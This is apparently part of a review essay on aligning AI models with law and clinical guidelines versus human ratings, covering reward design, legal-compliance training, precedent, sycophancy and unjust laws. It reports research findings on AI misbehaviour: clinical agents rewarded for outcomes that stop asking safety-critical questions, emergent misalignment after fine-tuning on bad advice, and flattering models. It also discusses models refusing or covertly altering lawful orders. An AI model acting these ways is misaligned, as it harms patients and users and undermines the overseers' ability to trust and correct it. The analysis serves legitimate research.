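Both dated search and better labels depend on a reliable record of what replaced what. De Martim argues that such a record needs to show both when a rule had legal effect and when it entered the official record. These dates differ if a law is retroactive. Suppose the invented legislature votes in June to apply the 21-day deadline to every tenancy that ended after 1 January. A landlord who sent the list in March, on day 25, would then count as late. A court deciding the claim needs the 21-day rule, but anyone judging whether the landlord was careless needs to know that the official deadline in March was still 30 days.

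Some countries publish their statutes in this form. The French tax database came from an official source, but Prior and colleagues had to use a private website because Germany has no authoritative, machine-readable public database of past versions of its statutes.

Case law is harder, because a later court may reject only part of a decision or do so without using the word "overrule". *Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders* (2026) cites an estimate that higher courts reverse about 7.8% of lower-court decisions, and calls automatic detection of overturned cases an unsolved problem. Its search tool therefore leaves out the general archive of opinions and covers lawyers' past briefs and internal guidance, which include alerts about overturned cases. Models that classify citations make errors a lawyer would find odd. In one example from Demir and Canbaz, a court corrected a claimant's overly broad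 reading of *Kail v. Heckler*, and the model classified this as narrowing *Kail* itself.

Many separate societies publish guidelines, and they do not always state which older guideline a new one replaces. Zeng and colleagues had to work out which guidelines had replaced which before they could start, because a similar title, a later date and the same publisher were not enough to show a replacement.

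An incomplete record of which documents have been replaced can make a model worse at catching outdated citations than having no record. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, asked four models to check whether answers cited replaced documents. They used internet technical standards because the publisher keeps a full list of replacements. The models saw the titles, dates and summaries of the old and new documents, and when they also had a correct record, they caught nearly every citation of a replaced document. The researchers then deleted 24 replacements from the record, so that it listed the old documents as still in force. Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 23 of these 24 errors without the record, but only 1 with the faulty record. GPT-5.5 caught 23 without it and 9 with it.

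When warned that the record might be incomplete, both models again caught most of the outdated citations they had started to miss, but they also rejected more citations that were still valid. Technical standards are simpler than law or medicine, and many of the replacements had almost the same title as the original, which made them easier to spot. Still, a hospital or law firm that uses a model to check citations could run each check with and without the record and have a person review any case where the results differ.

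## What happens when a model is trained to follow law or guidelines?

A search tool gives a model the right rule when it answers. Developers can also build rules into training by using a guideline or regulation to decide which of the model's answers earn a reward. Researchers have tried this with cancer guidelines and privacy law, mostly on small open models. Others have tried to learn from past decisions, made by online moderators in one case and doctors in another.

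### Rewarding the steps of a guideline

A clinical guideline works much like a flow chart. For example, when a patient has new back pain, the doctor checks for warning signs and, if there are none, advises against a scan. Bhatt and Zitnik (2026), in *Latent Decision Flow Rewards for Clinical Guideline Reasoning*, use such paths to train models with a method called GUIDER. It uses a process reward, a training score for the steps of a model's reasoning as well as its final answer.

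Paths are hard to reward, partly because several can be valid for the same patient. One doctor may ask about cancer before checking for nerve damage, while another does the reverse. British and Brazilian guidelines on chest pain reach the same advice by different steps when it comes to testing for troponin, a protein that leaks from damaged heart muscle. If the reward compares the model with only one valid path, it penalises the model for taking another.

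A valid path may also fail to answer the question. The back-pain path ends at "no scan", but the question may be which painkiller suits a patient with a stomach ulcer. A model could follow every step of the path and still recommend ibuprofen, which can make an ulcer bleed.

GUIDER trains one model in two roles. As the controller, the model learns to write guideline paths by next-word training on annotated examples. As the policy, it sees only the patient's case and writes its own path and an answer. Each round of training on a case goes like this:

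1. The controller writes four candidate paths.
2. A program scores each candidate by how many steps of the annotated path it contains, and gives the high scorers more weight.
3. The policy makes four attempts at the case.
4. The program gives each attempt a process score, which is higher if its path shares more words with the heavily weighted candidates.
5. The program combines the process score with a check of the answer.

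The total reward is:

R = R_answer + λ × R_answer × R_process

R_answer is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and Bhatt and Zitnik set λ to 0.2.

In an invented example with two candidates instead of four, candidate A contains every annotated step and scores 1, while candidate B contains half of them and scores 0.5. GUIDER's weighting formula then gives A a weight of 0.92 and B a weight of 0.08. Suppose the policy's path has a word overlap of 0.5 with A and 0.7 with B. Its process score is 0.92 × 1 × 0.5 + 0.08 × 0.5 × 0.7, or 0.49. If the answer is right, the reward is 1 + 0.2 × 0.49, or about 1.10. A right answer with an unrecognisable path still gets 1, and a wrong answer gets 0 however good its path is.

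A bonus of 0.10 can have a large effect because the training algorithm compares the rewards of the four attempts and divides by their spread. When all four answers are right, the rewards differ only because of the paths, so the whole update depends on the paths. When some answers are wrong, correctness affects the update far more than the path does. When all four are wrong, every reward is 0, and the model learns only from the controller's annotated path.

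The method handles alternative paths less well than its design suggests. The program scores the candidates against a single annotated path, so an equally valid route with different steps would count for little, like candidate B. The comparison also relies on shared words, a weakness that Bhatt and Zitnik acknowledge. For example, "creatinine normal" and "kidneys working well" describe similar findings but have no words in common.

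### Better adherence, worse answers

Bhatt and Zitnik trained Qwen3-14B, a mid-sized open model, mainly on cancer guidelines. They tested it on new cases from MedGUIDE, a benchmark of cancer treatment decisions. Adherence measures how closely the model's reasoning follows the guideline, apparently on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Training | Weighted accuracy | Guideline adherence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.3 | 47.2 |
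| Imitate answers | 78.0 | 53.1 |
| Imitate answers, then rewards for answers | 80.1 | 54.5 |
| Imitate paths and answers | 64.0 | 71.3 |
| Imitate paths and answers, then rewards for both | 68.2 | 71.6 |
| GUIDER | 82.5 | 73.5 |

Adding annotated paths to the examples raised adherence by 18 points and lowered accuracy by 14. Bhatt and Zitnik attribute the drop in accuracy to the two problems with paths described above. The training loss may also have contributed, because a fifty-word path counts for much more in the loss than the short answer after it.

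GUIDER scored highest on both adherence and accuracy. It started from the model trained only to imitate answers, so the fairest comparison is with the version of that model that was then rewarded for answers. GUIDER beat that version by 19 points on adherence and 2.4 points on accuracy. Its 14-point lead in accuracy over the model rewarded for both is harder to interpret, because that model had a worse starting point as well as a different reward.

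The training also seems to have taught the model some things specific to this benchmark. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had no such training, scored only 70.0 for accuracy and 67.2 for adherence on MedGUIDE. But it beat GUIDER on two of the three other sets of medical questions, scoring 2.8 to 1.9 and 2.6 to 2.4 out of 5. Another language model graded many of the answers, and Bhatt and Zitnik leave clinician evaluation to future work.

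High adherence to a guideline is only as good as the guideline itself. A reward based on the 2009 kidney guidance would have given higher scores to answers that included the race correction. Bhatt and Zitnik note that guidelines can contain contested demographic factors, and did not test whether GUIDER treats different groups of patients fairly.

### Models that stop asking questions

A reward for the right answer alone can teach a model to skip the steps that should lead to it. Murphy and Saenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents*, showed this with simulated patients and a small medical model, MedGemma 4B. In the emergency task, a patient has chest or abdominal pain. The model can ask about 18 findings, one at a time, before it chooses what to do. Its reward is:

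reward = value of the chosen action for this patient − 0.03 × number of questions

Murphy and Saenz set the values themselves and did not take them from a guideline. Because they wrote all the rules of the simulation, they could calculate the best possible strategy, which uses an average of 3.9 questions.

Training with this reward raised the average score on new cases from 0.251 to 0.285, but the average number of questions the model asked fell from 2.5 to 1.8. In one high-risk case, the best strategy is to ask four questions and then start emergency treatment, which earns a reward of 0.83. The trained model most often asked one question and admitted the patient to hospital, which earned 0.17. Such cases are rare, so this shortcut barely lowered the average score. The test included only two among its 60 patients, too few to show how common the problem is.

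The same thing happened after the model had learned a careful procedure. Murphy and Saenz first trained it to check for problems such as failing kidneys before it renewed a prescription. When they then rewarded it for the outcome, its average score rose from 0.318 to 0.431, but its score on the seven high-risk patients fell from 0.195 to 0.032. It also asked 1.3 questions per patient instead of 2.8.

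In the emergency task, Murphy and Saenz added a bonus for each question that reduced the uncertainty about the patient's condition, which helped somewhat. The average score rose to 0.313, and the share of moderate-risk cases in which at least one of twelve attempts came close to the best strategy rose from 38% to 67%. But the model still asked an average of only 2.1 questions.

The model can ask too few questions if the bonus is too small and too many if it is too large. In a task about doses of a blood thinner, the best strategy asks about three questions. The model asked 1.2 with a small bonus, 2.7 with a medium one and 4.1 with a large one. A developer who wants to reward procedural values, such as hearing both sides, would face the same problem. Too large a reward could produce a model that keeps hearing evidence after the answer is clear.

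Rewards did not repair gaps in the training examples either. When Murphy and Saenz removed every high-risk patient from the examples, the model never chose emergency treatment, so rewards had nothing to reinforce. When they kept 30% of these patients, the model chose it occasionally. Further training with the bonus raised the average score on high-risk cases from −0.285 to 0.092, but the share of these cases in which any of twelve attempts came close to the best strategy fell from 100% to 14%. The model had learned to avoid the worst mistakes but not what to do instead. If the same is true of real guidelines, developers cannot count on rewards to fill in what the guidelines leave out about pregnant women or the very old.

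### Privacy law and the EU AI Act

Regulations can supply rewards too, at least in principle. *Context Reasoner* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses the GDPR (the EU's data protection law), HIPAA (which protects medical records in the United States) and the EU AI Act. It describes each case by who sends the information, who receives it, whom it is about, what kind of information it is and on what condition it is sent. For example, a hospital might send anonymised patient records to researchers with the patients' consent. The model has to decide whether the law permits the transfer, prohibits it or does not apply.

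The model first imitated 5,080 worked analyses by DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model, which a checking program had screened. It then practised on the same cases and received a reward of 1 for the right verdict and 0 for a wrong one. Because the reward doesn't check the legal reasoning, a model that cites the wrong article still receives 1 if it correctly concludes "prohibited".

| Model | GDPR | HIPAA | AI Act | Average |
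|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 88.05% | 76.74% | 47.16% | 70.65% |
| OpenThinker-7B, the starting model | 87.26% | 81.39% | 70.50% | 79.71% |
| After imitation | 91.71% | 86.04% | 84.33% | 87.36% |
| After rewards | 92.19% | 88.37% | 84.33% | 88.29% |

The abstract reports a gain of 17.64 points over Qwen2.5, but about half of it was there before the legal training began. The gain over OpenThinker, a version of Qwen2.5 already trained on science and mathematics problems, is 8.58 points. The rewards account for only 0.93 of those points and, judging by the percentages, produced a net improvement of four answers in about 1,270. One of the four was among the 43 HIPAA cases, and it supplies most of the 0.93 because each law counts for a third of the average.

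The GDPR scores also look better than they are. In the dataset, 78% of the GDPR cases are labelled "prohibited", so a model that always gave that verdict would score about 78%. It is also unclear where the labels came from. Hu and colleagues describe all 6,348 cases as real, but 3,000 of them concern the AI Act, which only came into force in August 2024. Courts could not have decided thousands of cases under it by the following spring.

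Context Reasoner improved on tests outside these three laws. Compared with OpenThinker, it gained 9 points on LegalBench, a collection of American legal tasks, 2 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and 2 on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods. Some of these gains may come from recovering an ability to read cases that OpenThinker's science training had damaged. On questions testing this ability, such as who had sent the information, OpenThinker scored 61%, against 72% for Qwen2.5, and the legal training raised the score to 75%. TruthfulQA is the closest of these tests to general safety, but it does not measure whether a model would refuse a harmful request or keep a patient's secret.

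### When a model writes the cases and the labels

An overlapping team, Hu, Jing and colleagues (2025), tried to cover the AI Act and the GDPR more systematically in *Safety Compliance*. For each clause of both laws, they had DeepSeek-V3.1 write one case that the clause permits and one that it prohibits. This gave 2,696 cases, half of them for testing. DeepSeek-V3.1 also wrote worked analyses for a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, to imitate. The team then trained the resulting model, Compliance Reasoner, with rewards for giving the right verdict in the right format.

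Accuracy rose from 56.4% to 66.9% on the AI Act and from 65.4% to 77.3% on the GDPR, where guessing would give 50%. Imitation produced most of the improvement, as it did with Context Reasoner.

The labels are a serious weakness. DeepSeek-V3.1 had the intended verdict when it wrote each case, but when it later judged the finished cases, its verdicts matched the labels only 59% of the time for the AI Act and 64% for the GDPR. Either it cannot apply clauses that it can write cases about, or many of the cases lack the detail needed to settle the verdict. Three doctoral students rated a sample of 100 cases very highly for fit with the law, but rating a case's fit is easier than deciding it without the label. Compliance Reasoner may have improved partly by learning how DeepSeek-V3.1 tends to write a "permitted" case.

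On the same test, a version of Context Reasoner scored 57.2% on the AI Act cases, about the same as the untrained Qwen3-8B, and 62.9% on the GDPR cases, slightly worse than Qwen3-8B. Training on one collection of cases therefore brought little or no benefit on another collection under the same two laws. If many of the test's labels are wrong, those errors partly explain the poor results.

Llama Guard 3, a widely used filter for harmful content, scored 48% on both laws, no better than guessing. This suggests that the usual AI safety categories, such as violence or hate speech, are a poor guide to what these laws prohibit. Hu and colleagues used four existing safety datasets as source material for new legal cases written by Compliance Reasoner. That use does not show whether the legal training made the model safer.

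### Precedents from Reddit

Written rules are often vague, and courts use past cases to settle what they mean. In *Case Law Grounding*, Chen and Zhang (2025) tested whether past decisions could also help people and models judge online posts. The task in three Reddit communities was to decide whether moderators should keep or remove a comment. The task in two groups of people who had seen toxic posts before was to rate a post's toxicity on a five-point scale.

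Some participants worked from written rules, such as the community's guidelines. Others saw the 15 past cases most similar to the new one and marked which of them applied. The decision then followed from the past decisions in the cases they had marked. This resembles what a judge does in following some precedents and distinguishing others. A language model went through both procedures as well. These are the gains in accuracy from using cases instead of rules, in percentage points:

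| Group | People | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Raters who had seen toxic posts but not been targets | 16.7 | 23.6 |
| Raters who had also been targets | 19.1 | 20.8 |
| r/Coronavirus | 23.3 | 23.9 |
| r/Games | 16.0 | 32.9 |
| r/AmItheAsshole | 3.3, not significant | 10.6, not significant |

Users of r/AmItheAsshole ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. Chen and Zhang suggest that its moderators tolerate ambiguous comments, so past cases have less to clarify.

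The gains depended on requiring participants to follow the precedents. Participants also gave their own verdicts after reading the past cases. In the four groups with significant gains, these verdicts were no more accurate than decisions based on the written rules. In r/AmItheAsshole, participants' own verdicts were more accurate than those bound by precedent, and 20 points more accurate than decisions based on the rules.

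Accuracy here means matching what the group actually decided. Making people follow a group's past decisions is a good way to reproduce its next decision, including any prejudice in it.

The precedents in this study also differ greatly from court rulings. A removed comment comes with no reasons, unlike the deposit ruling, and the toxicity "precedents" are just ratings by individual people. The written rules, which are the closest thing in the experiment to institutional text, performed worse than the precedents. So the study is some evidence for individual judgments over written rules, at least where the rules are vague. But Chen and Zhang did not train any model on the cases, so this evidence is about what to put in a model's prompt.

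### When doctors override the software

Clinical software recommends treatments, and doctors often do something else. One review found that they overrode between 46% and 96% of alerts about drugs, depending on the study. Singh, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Disagreement*, propose to treat each override as a preference, like a rater's choice between two answers. They work at Altitude, a company with clinical software in use. Their formula extends the one for ordinary ratings:

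P(doctor prefers own choice) = sigmoid(β × [R(own choice) − R(recommendation)])

Both values of R depend on the patient's condition and on how the clinic is paid. Doctors who are more skilled at the treatment have a larger β, so their choices count for more.

How doctors are paid can change which action they prefer. Suppose the software recommends that a family doctor start a patient with heart failure on an SGLT2 inhibitor, a drug that reduces hospital admissions, but the doctor refers the patient to a cardiologist instead. If insurers pay for each visit, the referral brings in money and protects the doctor from blame, and nobody loses income when treatment starts late. If the clinic is paid for meeting health targets, it earns more when the doctor starts the drug at once. A reward model trained on cases where doctors at pay-per-visit clinics overrode the software would learn to score referral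 higher, even though no doctor gave money as a reason.

Singh and colleagues argue that payment influences doctors' decisions slowly, through what a clinic has the staff to do and what its doctors have had the chance to learn, rather than through doctors checking each patient's insurance before deciding. Individual preferences can therefore reflect an institution's incentives. The same may be true of ordinary raters. For example, a rater paid per comparison has a reason to favour answers that are quick to read.

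Differences in skill can also distort the data. Suppose 35 of a clinic's 50 doctors refuse to start the drug because they have never prescribed it, while the 15 experienced ones accept the recommendation. A simple reward model rates the drug as a bad choice and stops recommending it. Weighting the votes by skill and adding them up reverses this only if each experienced doctor counts more than 2.3 times as much as an inexperienced one, so the developer has to make β rise steeply enough with skill.

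Skill is also hard to estimate. The proposal measures it by how well the current reward model predicts a doctor's choices, so an expert who rightly disagrees with the model could look incompetent. Singh and colleagues would guard against this by checking the model against patients' outcomes. They also point out that once the software stops recommending a drug, doctors can no longer accept or override that recommendation, so the data that might reveal the mistake are never collected.

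This is a proposal with illustrative numbers, and its designers have not yet reported testing it. Altitude's deployment operates under contracts that pay for outcomes, so the company has an interest in the claim that such contracts produce the best training data. The heart failure example is plausible without that claim, because how doctors are paid affects their habits.

### Patient notes in place of ratings

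Preference data can come from hospital records without human raters. Tan, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment*, used records of about 25,000 intensive-care stays by patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A language model used each discharge summary to score the patient's course from 1 (a rapid death) to 5 (a good recovery). On a sample of 150, its scores agreed with those of three clinicians almost as closely as the clinicians agreed with each other.

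The researchers paired patients with different scores and trained a reward model to prefer the better course. They then used it to train a program, not a language model, that chooses doses of fluids and of drugs that raise blood pressure. Patients whose real treatment was closer to the program's choices spent more days without organ support. The program did about as well on deaths as one trained on survival alone.

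This does not show that following the program would help patients. Those whose treatment differed most from its choices also received more drugs and fluids, probably often because they were sicker. Tan and colleagues adjusted for how ill patients were at the start, but not for how their condition changed afterwards, and they describe their results as associations. The discharge summaries are also an imperfect guide to good treatment. Clinicians wrote them already knowing how the patient had fared, so a high score may reflect good luck as much as good decisions.

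### Effects outside law and medicine

Training on one kind of professional advice can change how a model behaves in conversations about other things. The clearest evidence comes from training on bad advice. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that fine-tuning GPT-4o on wrong answers from any one of eight fields, including health and law, made it misaligned on unrelated questions. The researchers generated 6,000 questions in each field and had a model write the wrong answers. Subtly wrong answers had a slightly larger effect than obviously wrong ones. In other work on the same effect, models have recommended self-harm or expressed a wish to take over the world.

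The effect also appears in an open model. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) fine-tuned Olmo 3 7B on wrong advice about cars, careers or education. Before fine-tuning, more than 95% of the model's answers to the test questions were aligned. Afterwards, more than 40% were misaligned. Misaligned answers were most common on questions about safety and harm, but also appeared in everyday advice about relationships.

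Mixing ordinary text into the training data can largely prevent bad advice on one subject from causing misalignment on others. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes six models whose training data was half bad advice and half ordinary chat. Five of them, including both trained on bad medical advice, showed almost no misalignment on other subjects. The sixth, trained on risky financial advice, gave misaligned answers 18% of the time.

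A model wrote this bad advice to be wrong, in the form of a chatbot's replies, so none of it was institutional text. One plausible explanation for the spread is that the model learns to act like an assistant who would give such advice. An outdated guideline doesn't give that impression, because the people who wrote it were trying to help and were usually careful. Case law is also a small part of general training data, so old rulings there seem unlikely to make a model broadly malicious. A hospital that fine-tunes a model only on its own records has more reason to check for this, and could do so with a few dozen questions unrelated to medicine.

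There is much less evidence on whether careful legal or medical text makes a model more careful elsewhere. Context Reasoner's 2-point gain on TruthfulQA is a small hint that it might, but the model was partly recovering from earlier training.

These studies also don't show whether institutional text trains a model better than ratings do, because none trained one copy of a model with each on the same questions. Bhatt and Zitnik compared GUIDER with other rewards for correct answers or sound reasoning, and Tan and colleagues compared discharge summaries with rewards based on survival and vital signs. A direct test could use several thousand questions from patients to train one copy of a model on rewards from the guidelines, a second on the preferences of ordinary raters, and a third on the preferences of clinicians. Without the third copy, better results from the guidelines might only mean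 that specialists know more medicine than the public.

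## Does institutional text have a better claim to guide a model than ratings do?

Even directly comparing training on institutional text with training on ratings would not fully settle the question, because someone has to decide which behaviour is better. Suppose a landlord asks a chatbot for a letter that will scare a tenant out of claiming a deposit. Raters who own property might prefer the most frightening draft, although the deposit statute gives the tenant a right to the money. A developer who sides with the statute needs a reason why the legislature's view should count for more than the raters', and several scholars have tried to give one.

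### Why law might come first

Nay (2023) argues in *Law Informs Code* that law is the best available source of values that a whole society could accept. Philosophers have proposed many ethical theories, but no body has the authority to choose between them, and a developer who built one into a model would have no accepted way to revise it. Surveys of moral opinion go out of date quickly, and nobody has agreed to follow the answers. Law, by contrast, has courts to settle disputes about its meaning and legislatures to amend it. Nay also thinks legislation reveals public attitudes better than polls do, because legislators can lose their seats if they misjudge the public. A ban on using a phone while driving, for instance, is evidence of how much danger voters will accept for convenience.

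Legal texts can also teach a model what to do in situations its instructions don't cover. *Large Language Models as Fiduciaries* (Nay, 2023) gives the example of an AI adviser told to maximise a client's savings. In the extreme case, it could bet against some companies' shares and then cause a plane crash that lowers their price. No set of instructions or crowd-sourced labels can cover every such case. Courts, however, have a long record of applying legal standards to situations nobody had foreseen. One such standard is fiduciary duty, which requires an adviser to act with care and loyalty towards the client. Nay turned US court opinions on this duty into thousands of test labels. An OpenAI model from 2020 got 27% of them right, worse than guessing, and the company's latest model in January 2023 got 78%. This was only a first step, because recognising disloyalty in a written case is easier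 than passing up a profitable chance to be disloyal.

Nay would still use ratings to fit a model to its own user, much as a contract sets out what one client wants. Public law would limit what the model may do to everyone else.

In *Aligning Artificial Intelligence to the Law*, Boeglin (2026) argues for a law-first approach on more practical grounds. In one of his examples, a user asks an AI assistant to book the best hotel in Speedway, Indiana, during the Indianapolis 500, when a room costs $1,000. The assistant has to work out whether the user wants to see the race or just needs a bed. Lawyers have dealt with human agents in this position for centuries. Contract law uses past dealings and trade custom to interpret vague instructions. The duty of loyalty forbids an agent from choosing the room that pays someone else a bigger commission. Criminal law prohibits hacking the hotel's booking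 system to get a discount, even if the user wouldn't mind.

Boeglin also argues that law is easier to learn than ethics, because lawyers agree about what is legal more often than people agree about what is right. As evidence, he says that US appeal courts affirm over 90% of trial court decisions. That figure overstates the agreement, because appeal judges defer to trial judges on many points and so often affirm rulings they would not have made themselves. His suggestion that a model could learn the law by observing what judges do is more seriously flawed, because the model would also learn each judge's habits, as the bail and asylum studies make clear.

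Kolt and colleagues make the more modest claim that law is a lower bound. A safe and ethical model should at least comply with it, while other methods supply the rest. Their main reason is how law is made. In a democracy, people can vote for legislators, comment on regulations and sit on juries. A company, by contrast, writes its model's specification with little public input, and outsiders cannot inspect many of the leading reward models.

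This argument supports only valid law, which is just part of what a legal archive contains. Losing briefs, failed bills and overruled opinions are also institutional text, but no democratic process endorsed them. A developer therefore cannot claim a legislature's legitimacy for a model just by training it on a legal archive.

Caputo focuses more on how judges reason than on what the law requires. A judge with a new case looks for the pattern in earlier ones. If two readings fit equally well, the judge chooses between them on grounds of justice or policy, then gives reasons that guide the next judge. A language model also extends patterns from past text and receives requests that several answers would fit. Suppose a developer's principles require a chatbot to be honest and kind, and a user asks whether a relative suffered before dying. A model that followed legal method would compare the request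 with past decisions on similar ones and explain which principle mattered more here. When similar requests came later, the model could follow that decision or explain why the new request was different.

Such a method would make a model's choices easier to predict and criticise, but it would not make the principles themselves legitimate. A company's rules would still be its own even if it interpreted them as carefully as any judge.

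### What a preference is evidence of

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan et al., 2024) argues that satisfying preferences is the wrong goal. People form preferences from their values and reasons, so a preference is only a clue to what matters to them. For example, most users might say they would enjoy a model that writes copyrighted stories, but some of them might oppose it after thinking about the stories' authors.

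Raters also tend to judge something narrower than their own preferences, such as which of two replies is more helpful or less harmful. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that training on ratings already teaches a model a standard for its role, even though developers describe it as satisfying preferences. They propose making that standard explicit and having the people a system affects negotiate it for each role. On their account, a good assistant helps a user understand a hard choice without pretending to know which option is best, and refuses to harm other people on the user's behalf.

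The weak point is that this negotiation has not taken place for most AI systems. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that a model could follow standards that people would hypothetically accept, but someone, probably the developer, would have to guess what those are. They also point out that disagreement matters less when a system affects hardly anyone except its user. For systems that affect others, legislatures are one of the few existing places where people with opposed interests negotiate binding rules. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues include legal norms among their standards, so their position is closer to Nay's than it first appears.

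They also criticise how developers combine ratings. They cite a proof that training a reward model on many people's ratings amounts to a voting system called the Borda count, which favours the option with the best average result against all the others. Suppose 100 raters compare three answers to a medical question: a short one, a full one, and a full one with jokes. Fifty-five raters rank them in that order. The other 45 rank the full answer first, then the one with jokes, then the short one.

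| Answer | Against short | Against full | Against full with jokes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | – | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| Full | 45% | – | 100% | 72.5% |
| Full with jokes | 45% | 0% | – | 22.5% |

If raters see each pair equally often, the reward model scores the full answer highest, although most raters prefer the short one. If the developer drops the answer with jokes, the short one scores highest. The choice of which answers to show raters therefore decides which group's preference prevails here. A legislature's agenda can have the same effect on a vote, but legislators, unlike raters, know that they are voting.

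### What ratings can add

Ratings have some advantages over statutes. A developer can ask raters about a new kind of request within a month of its appearance, while a legislature may take years to respond. Raters also judge the model's own answers. No law describes how to tell someone that their novel is dull, or how much detail to give a frightened patient, but most people can tell a tactful answer from a clumsy one.

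Ratings can also bring in people whom institutions left out. For example, a developer can ask pregnant women, whom drug trials usually exclude, to rate answers about pregnancy. Their ratings can show whether an answer addressed their concerns, though not whether a drug is safe. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest choosing raters from the people a given harm would affect most, partly because they tend to know more about it. A simple majority of all raters could outvote them. If most raters don't notice a slur against a small group, for instance, the model learns that the slur is acceptable.

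Training on ratings has also worked well in practice. In the InstructGPT study, raters preferred the answers of a model with 1.3 billion parameters, trained on human examples and ratings, to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. These raters were similar to the people who had supplied the training data, so the test favored the smaller model. Still, the result helps explain why almost every developer adopted the method.

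Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept ratings for narrow tasks such as planning a trip or helping with mathematics homework. In these cases, people usually know how they would trade one value against another, such as time against comfort. The method becomes a problem when a developer uses it for a general assistant that advises people on their health, marriage and legal rights.

### Raters who like flattery

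People tend to rate an answer highly if it agrees with them. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma and colleagues analysed existing preference data and found that agreement with the user's views was among the best predictors of which answer a rater chose. They also tested the reward model behind Anthropic's Claude 2 on 266 common misconceptions. It scored a well-written answer that endorsed the misconception higher than a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction with a helpful explanation did much better, but for the hardest misconceptions the reward model still scored the endorsing answer higher 45% of the time.

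People can give high ratings to flattery that harms them. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng and colleagues, 2025) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than other people did, even when the user described deceiving someone. In two experiments with 1,604 people, those who discussed a personal conflict with a flattering model became surer that they were right and less willing to make peace. They also rated its answers as better and were more willing to use it again, so a developer who trained on those ratings would have reinforced the harm.

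OpenAI had a similar problem in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o using an extra reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, among other changes. The model became so flattering that OpenAI withdrew the update within days. In *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025), the company said the new reward had probably weakened the main one, which had been limiting flattery.

Clinicians may also reward an answer's length and tone. In a 2023 study in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, Ayers and colleagues had licensed health professionals compare ChatGPT's answers to 195 patients' questions with answers that physicians had posted on Reddit. The evaluators preferred the chatbot in 78.6% of 585 comparisons. But its answers averaged 211 words against the physicians' 52, and the study did not separately check the answers for accuracy. The chatbot may well have given better advice, but we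 can't tell from the votes alone whether the evaluators preferred it for that or for its long, warm replies.

### Raters and experts who disagree

Raters also often disagree with each other. The contractors who trained InstructGPT agreed on about 73% of comparisons, where chance would give about 50%. In Anthropic's early work, its researchers agreed with its crowdworkers only about 63% of the time. Many comparisons have no right answer, and some of the disagreement reflects different tastes. If every comparison did have a right answer and everyone made independent mistakes at the same rate, 73% agreement would mean that each person was right about 84% of the time, and 63% would mean about 75%.

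Expertise only partly solves this problem. For OpenAI's *HealthBench* (2025), physicians judged whether chatbots' medical answers met written criteria. A language model's verdicts matched the physicians' about as well as the physicians' matched each other, so the physicians must have disagreed fairly often. Physicians also disagree about questions that have a correct answer. Elmore and colleagues (2015) had 115 pathologists diagnose breast biopsies. Their diagnoses matched those of an expert panel 75% of the time overall, but only 48% of the time for atypia (abnormal cells that are not cancer).

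Judges often disagree too, as the asylum and bail studies showed, but a higher court can settle their disagreements. It can choose between two readings of the deposit statute and explain its choice, whereas a reward model only averages the ratings.

### Unjust laws

The worst laws are a serious problem for anyone who wants a model to follow the law. The US Fugitive Slave Act of 1850, which Congress passed by the normal procedure, required officials to return people who had escaped slavery. It paid a commissioner $10 for sending someone back but only $5 for setting them free. A model that always obeyed the law would have enforced such laws, as did the northern judges Robert Cover describes in *Justice Accused* (1975), who hated slavery but believed that their office required them to.

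Kolt and colleagues say that a well-aligned model would not comply with laws that support slavery, genocide or racial discrimination. This is surely right, but it means that law is not strictly a lower bound on good conduct. If it were, refusing to obey a law that required returning people who had escaped slavery could never be good conduct. The bound holds only for laws that pass some further moral test, and the harder cases are laws where people disagree about whether they pass. Kolt and colleagues give the example of a tax that mainly hurts a minority too weak to change it through elections.

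Boeglin replies that the remedy for a bad law is to reform it for everyone, and asks why AI should follow different rules from people. This argument has some force in an ordinary democracy, but much less where the law's victims cannot vote, as enslaved people could not. People also don't always follow the rules. Some northern juries refused to convict those who had helped people escape slavery. An unjust law is harder to enforce when officials and jurors have to cooperate, and that obstacle would disappear if obedient models took over their work.

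Kolt and colleagues warn that letting a model choose which laws to obey could make the law less certain, undermine its equal application and eventually erode the rule of law. Scale makes this worse, because one judge's conscience affects the cases in one courtroom, while a popular model could make the same choice in millions of conversations. Its developer could also influence that choice without telling anyone.

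Kolt and colleagues suggest international human rights law as one possible check when a country's own law violates universal rights. A model that refused to help with slavery could cite Article 4 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which bans it, instead of relying on its own moral views. Courts in many countries similarly strike down statutes that conflict with a constitution. Anthropic drew on the Declaration for Claude's first constitution in 2023, though Kolt and colleagues note that the revised version no longer incorporates such legal texts.

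Human rights work best as a check on extreme cases. The Declaration protects both free expression and privacy, for example, but does not specify which should prevail when a newspaper publishes a politician's medical records. Countries have also not all accepted the same treaties, and the United States has never ratified the Convention on the Rights of the Child. When a court strikes down a statute, it publishes its reasons and the losing side can often appeal, but someone a chatbot turns away usually gets neither reasons nor a way to appeal.

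How a model disobeys also matters. If it declines to draft a deportation order, the official can see the refusal and is still free to write the order, whereas secretly altering the order takes the decision away from the official. Open refusal therefore does much less damage to the rule of law than covert resistance, and it would have been enough to keep a model from taking part in the work of the 1850 commissioners.

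### Where the law is silent

Most of what people ask a chatbot raises no legal question. A user can lawfully cut off a brother, quit a job without a plan or send an ex-partner a cruel but harmless poem. Some of these gaps in the law are deliberate. The US Constitution's protection of free speech, for instance, keeps legislators from banning many things that most people would consider wrong to say, so a model that treated everything legal as acceptable would misread the law.

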